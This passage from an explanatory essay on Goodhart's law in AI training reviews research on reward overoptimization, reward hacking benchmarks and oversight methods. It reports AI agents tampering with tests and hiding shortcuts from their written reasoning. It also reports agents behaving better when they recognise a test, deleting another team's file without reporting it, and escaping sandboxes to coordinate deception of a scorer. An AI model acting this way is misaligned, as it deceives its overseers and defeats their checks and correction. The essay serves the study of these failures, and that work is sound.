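An overseer could make this mistake without watching any results. Suppose she asks a prediction market how well each summary will work. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. She would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed. The market would forecast better than she does, but it would be forecasting U instead of V.

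Avoiding these errors lowers performance. In the loan task, the only loss was the unwanted extra score from using nationality. In other tasks, the loss could include performance that people want. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can find the best policy if approval is ideal, and that it does at least as well as an expert if approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do from each new situation. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing individual problems is usually enough.

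Debate and MONA could work together, because MONA does not address single-step tricks and debate could help an overseer spot them. Two systems would argue about whether a proposed step was sensible before the agent took it. But people do not have time to judge every step, so developers would probably train a model to predict their verdicts, as Irving and colleagues propose for debate. That model would be another proxy. Irving and colleagues suggest checking it by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates, but a sample of ordinary debates could easily miss the rare arguments that fool only the model.

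## What can experiments on AI models show?

Experimenters must measure both the proxy, U, and the true objective, V, to see the proxy fail, and collecting enough human judgements to do this is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large AI model in place of human judges. Later researchers have studied agents that can tamper with the tests that score them. Both kinds of experiment can refute a claim of safety far more easily than they can establish one.

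### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues started with a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human ratings and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used most of these choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

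As the pressure grew, the proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, the gain in the gold score closely follows these formulas:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α reflects the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Both vary with the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The table uses invented values, with α = 1 and β = 0.2.

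| Answers generated, n | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0 |

In this example, the gain peaks soon after 1,000 answers, but a formula that fits the early part of the curve can predict the later part. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula still held. Few other claims about Goodhart's law have passed a test of this kind.

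Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would have kept the gold score rising, so something else must have caused it to fall. A language model five times as large gained less from optimisation, but it exploited the proxy no more than the smaller model did, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mild evidence that larger models do not automatically exploit a given proxy more, though the comparison involved only two sizes, both very small by present standards.

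Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another. Penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

The main weakness is that the gold reward is synthetic. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate an answer, the experiment counts it as a real improvement. The two models also had the same basic design, so they may have made some of the same errors where people would not. The curves show how one learned model diverges from another that supplied its training labels, and the gap between a learned model and what people want could be larger or have a different shape.

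Later experiments reproduced the pattern but had the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Correcting for the length of answers, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

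Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, the average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data helps only slowly. If p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling set by the data by about 8%.

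The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This gives designers a rough rule for setting K from M, at least where the gold model is a good substitute for people.

### Agents that can reach the test

In these experiments, a model could change its score only by writing a different answer. Coding agents can also edit the tests, write code that recognises them, or search for the expected output. Wang and colleagues describe four levels of reward hacking, from lowest to highest: exaggerating surface features such as length, fabricating reasoning, manipulating the judge, and tampering of the kind coding agents can do. They expect systems to move up these levels as their capabilities grow.

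Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini used ImpossibleBench (ICLR 2026) to measure how often AI agents cheat on programming tests, which is one form of Goodhart's law. They took ordinary programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might require a function that adds 2 and 3, while the test accepts only 6. An agent can pass only by breaking the specification, so its pass rate is its cheating rate, and nobody has to judge its motives. Stronger models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

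The design makes detection of cheating almost certain, but only for tasks that have no honest solution. An agent that cheats when honest work is impossible might not cheat when honest work is merely slow, and the reverse is also possible.

Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage*, published in November 2025, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. When it began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its scores rose on all six evaluations of misaligned behaviour. In one of these, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. A comparison run used the same environments but discouraged cheating.

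The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. It behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, so the tests most like the safety training gave the most misleading results. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misalignment. The study shows that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour under realistic conditions, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose environments that were open to cheating and gave the model information on how to cheat.

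### How often do current models cheat?

The security company Gray Swan began publishing independent results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

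| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most capable available and cheat the least, so greater capability does not always bring more cheating. However, the estimated cheating rates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

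Other tests give much higher rates. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the honest success rate was 26.1%. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of logs from one benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs in another study.

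Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models an instruction made cheating more common. Forbidding particular tricks also pushed some of the cheating from searching the web towards probing the computers that ran the test, as happened with the programmer whose manager banned his script.

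The kind of task can matter even more than the model. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) checked the action logs of six models, most from 2024 and 2025, to see whether they followed instructions about how to work. The models complied 97% of the time when asked to keep an audit trail, 4% when asked to mask private data and 0% when asked to open files one at a time. Removing the tool that let them process many files at once raised compliance with the last instruction to 75%. The average compliance rate across such tasks therefore depends mostly on which ones the tester includes.

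A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment using a task with a planted shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

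Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor in both conditions, but a tester who saw only the 7% rate would underestimate the rate in the other condition by a factor of almost five. The model also cheated on a public programming task with an accidental flaw, and it sometimes misreported the numbers its code used, which at first made the automatic grader look mistaken.

Accidental flaws can have serious consequences. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped the isolated computers they were running on and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

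### The penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), this text has been very useful to safety researchers, who can check it for behaviour that the final answer would not reveal. A model that intends to cheat will often write this in its reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

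Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training. This looked like a large improvement, but features of the model's solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

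If those features track the number of hacks, the figures imply the following changes for every 100 hacks at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of hacking terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

Hacks that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, but a count of hacking terms would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half. The terms became rarer much faster than mentions of hacks did, so the model presumably also used fewer or vaguer words when it did mention a hack.

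In Goodhart's terms, the true objective was for the model to take fewer shortcuts, and the proxy was reasoning that showed no sign of them. The proxy was good at first, since the model mentioned almost nine in ten of the shortcuts it took. It became worse once training rewarded the model for keeping signs of shortcuts out of its reasoning. The reasoning had been useful as a safety measure partly because nothing was optimising it.

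When Google excluded the reasoning from the penalty in a similar run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. But the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so it does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google could detect the failure because it also measured features of the solutions, which did not depend on what the model wrote. Without this second measure, the 61% fall would have looked like success.

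### What does a clean test prove?

Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. How much a result like the first one proves depends partly on the number of trials. If a system fails at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

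If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials drops below 5% when pn exceeds about 3. So if no failures occur, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This limit is 1% after 300 trials without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million such trials. A service that handles a million tasks a day could pass 3,000 tests and still fail a thousand times a day.

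The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose a tester runs 100 trials in each of 30 environments and sees no failures. If the environment determines whether the model cheats, repeating trials in the same environment adds almost no information, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 3/30, or 10%, than to 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

Failures can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A lack of cheating among agents tested alone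 would therefore reveal little about how they behave in a team.

Testers must also recognise failures. If they catch only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(s × n). At the end of Google's training run, someone who relied on the written reasoning could have caught at most 64% of hacks, which would raise the limit to about 4.7/n. This adjustment assumes the tester knows s. Because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This makes s close to 1 for the planted shortcuts but does not help with any others.

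Even a perfect count covers only the situations the tester sampled. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, thousands of recognisable tests can establish an upper limit on its failure rate only for tests of that kind. Testers can reduce this problem by using tasks from ordinary use, but they may wait a long time for a rare temptation to occur.

The bound also covers only the optimisation pressure the tester applied. A thousand random samples would have about a 40% chance of missing the thin spike that made a nearly perfect proxy catastrophic, while a strong enough optimiser would reach it almost every time.

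Limiting optimisation can make the bound useful again, because choosing the best of k answers makes any given answer at most k times as likely as before. If 30,000 ordinary answers contain no failures, the failure rate is at most about 0.01%, so choosing the best of 100 answers can raise it to at most about 1%. This assumes that the prompts are similar and that each failure lies in a single answer.

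### Which results should change people's minds?

A successful experiment is weak evidence for a proposal if almost any other proposal would have predicted the same result. Proposers therefore need to state their predictions in advance, preferably for a level of optimization pressure nobody has yet tried, as Gao and colleagues did with 60,000 answers. The other proposals can be tested this way, but coherent extrapolated volition cannot be until somebody defines it precisely.

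| Proposal | Result that would count against it | Result that would raise confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for stopping optimisation early | V falls before the rule says to stop | The rule predicts the peak in new tasks, with people judging V |
| A system that is uncertain about its goal | It starts to ignore corrections as it learns more | It still accepts them after learning all it can about a target with a planted error |
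| Debate | Stronger debaters make judges less accurate on questions with known answers | Accuracy rises with the debaters' skill, even when one side tries to hide its errors |
| Approving each step in advance (MONA) | The system learns plans across several steps that the overseer cannot follow | Such plans stay absent in long tasks with many possible shortcuts |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Reported cheating falls, but a separate check finds as much as before | Both measures fall together as training continues |

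The planted error in the second row matters because a system with a correct target may be right to stop listening to people. Experimenters who plant an error know where T differs from V, so they can check whether the system stays cautious when people need it to.

Success should also count for more when it comes with an explanation that makes further predictions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as cheating, more common. If researchers could use such measurements to repeatedly and correctly predict when cheating will appear in larger training runs, they would have a reason to trust predictions about conditions they had not tested. A low cheating rate alone is not enough reason, because the model might have better values or be better at recognizing tests, or the test scenarios might be poorly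 chosen.
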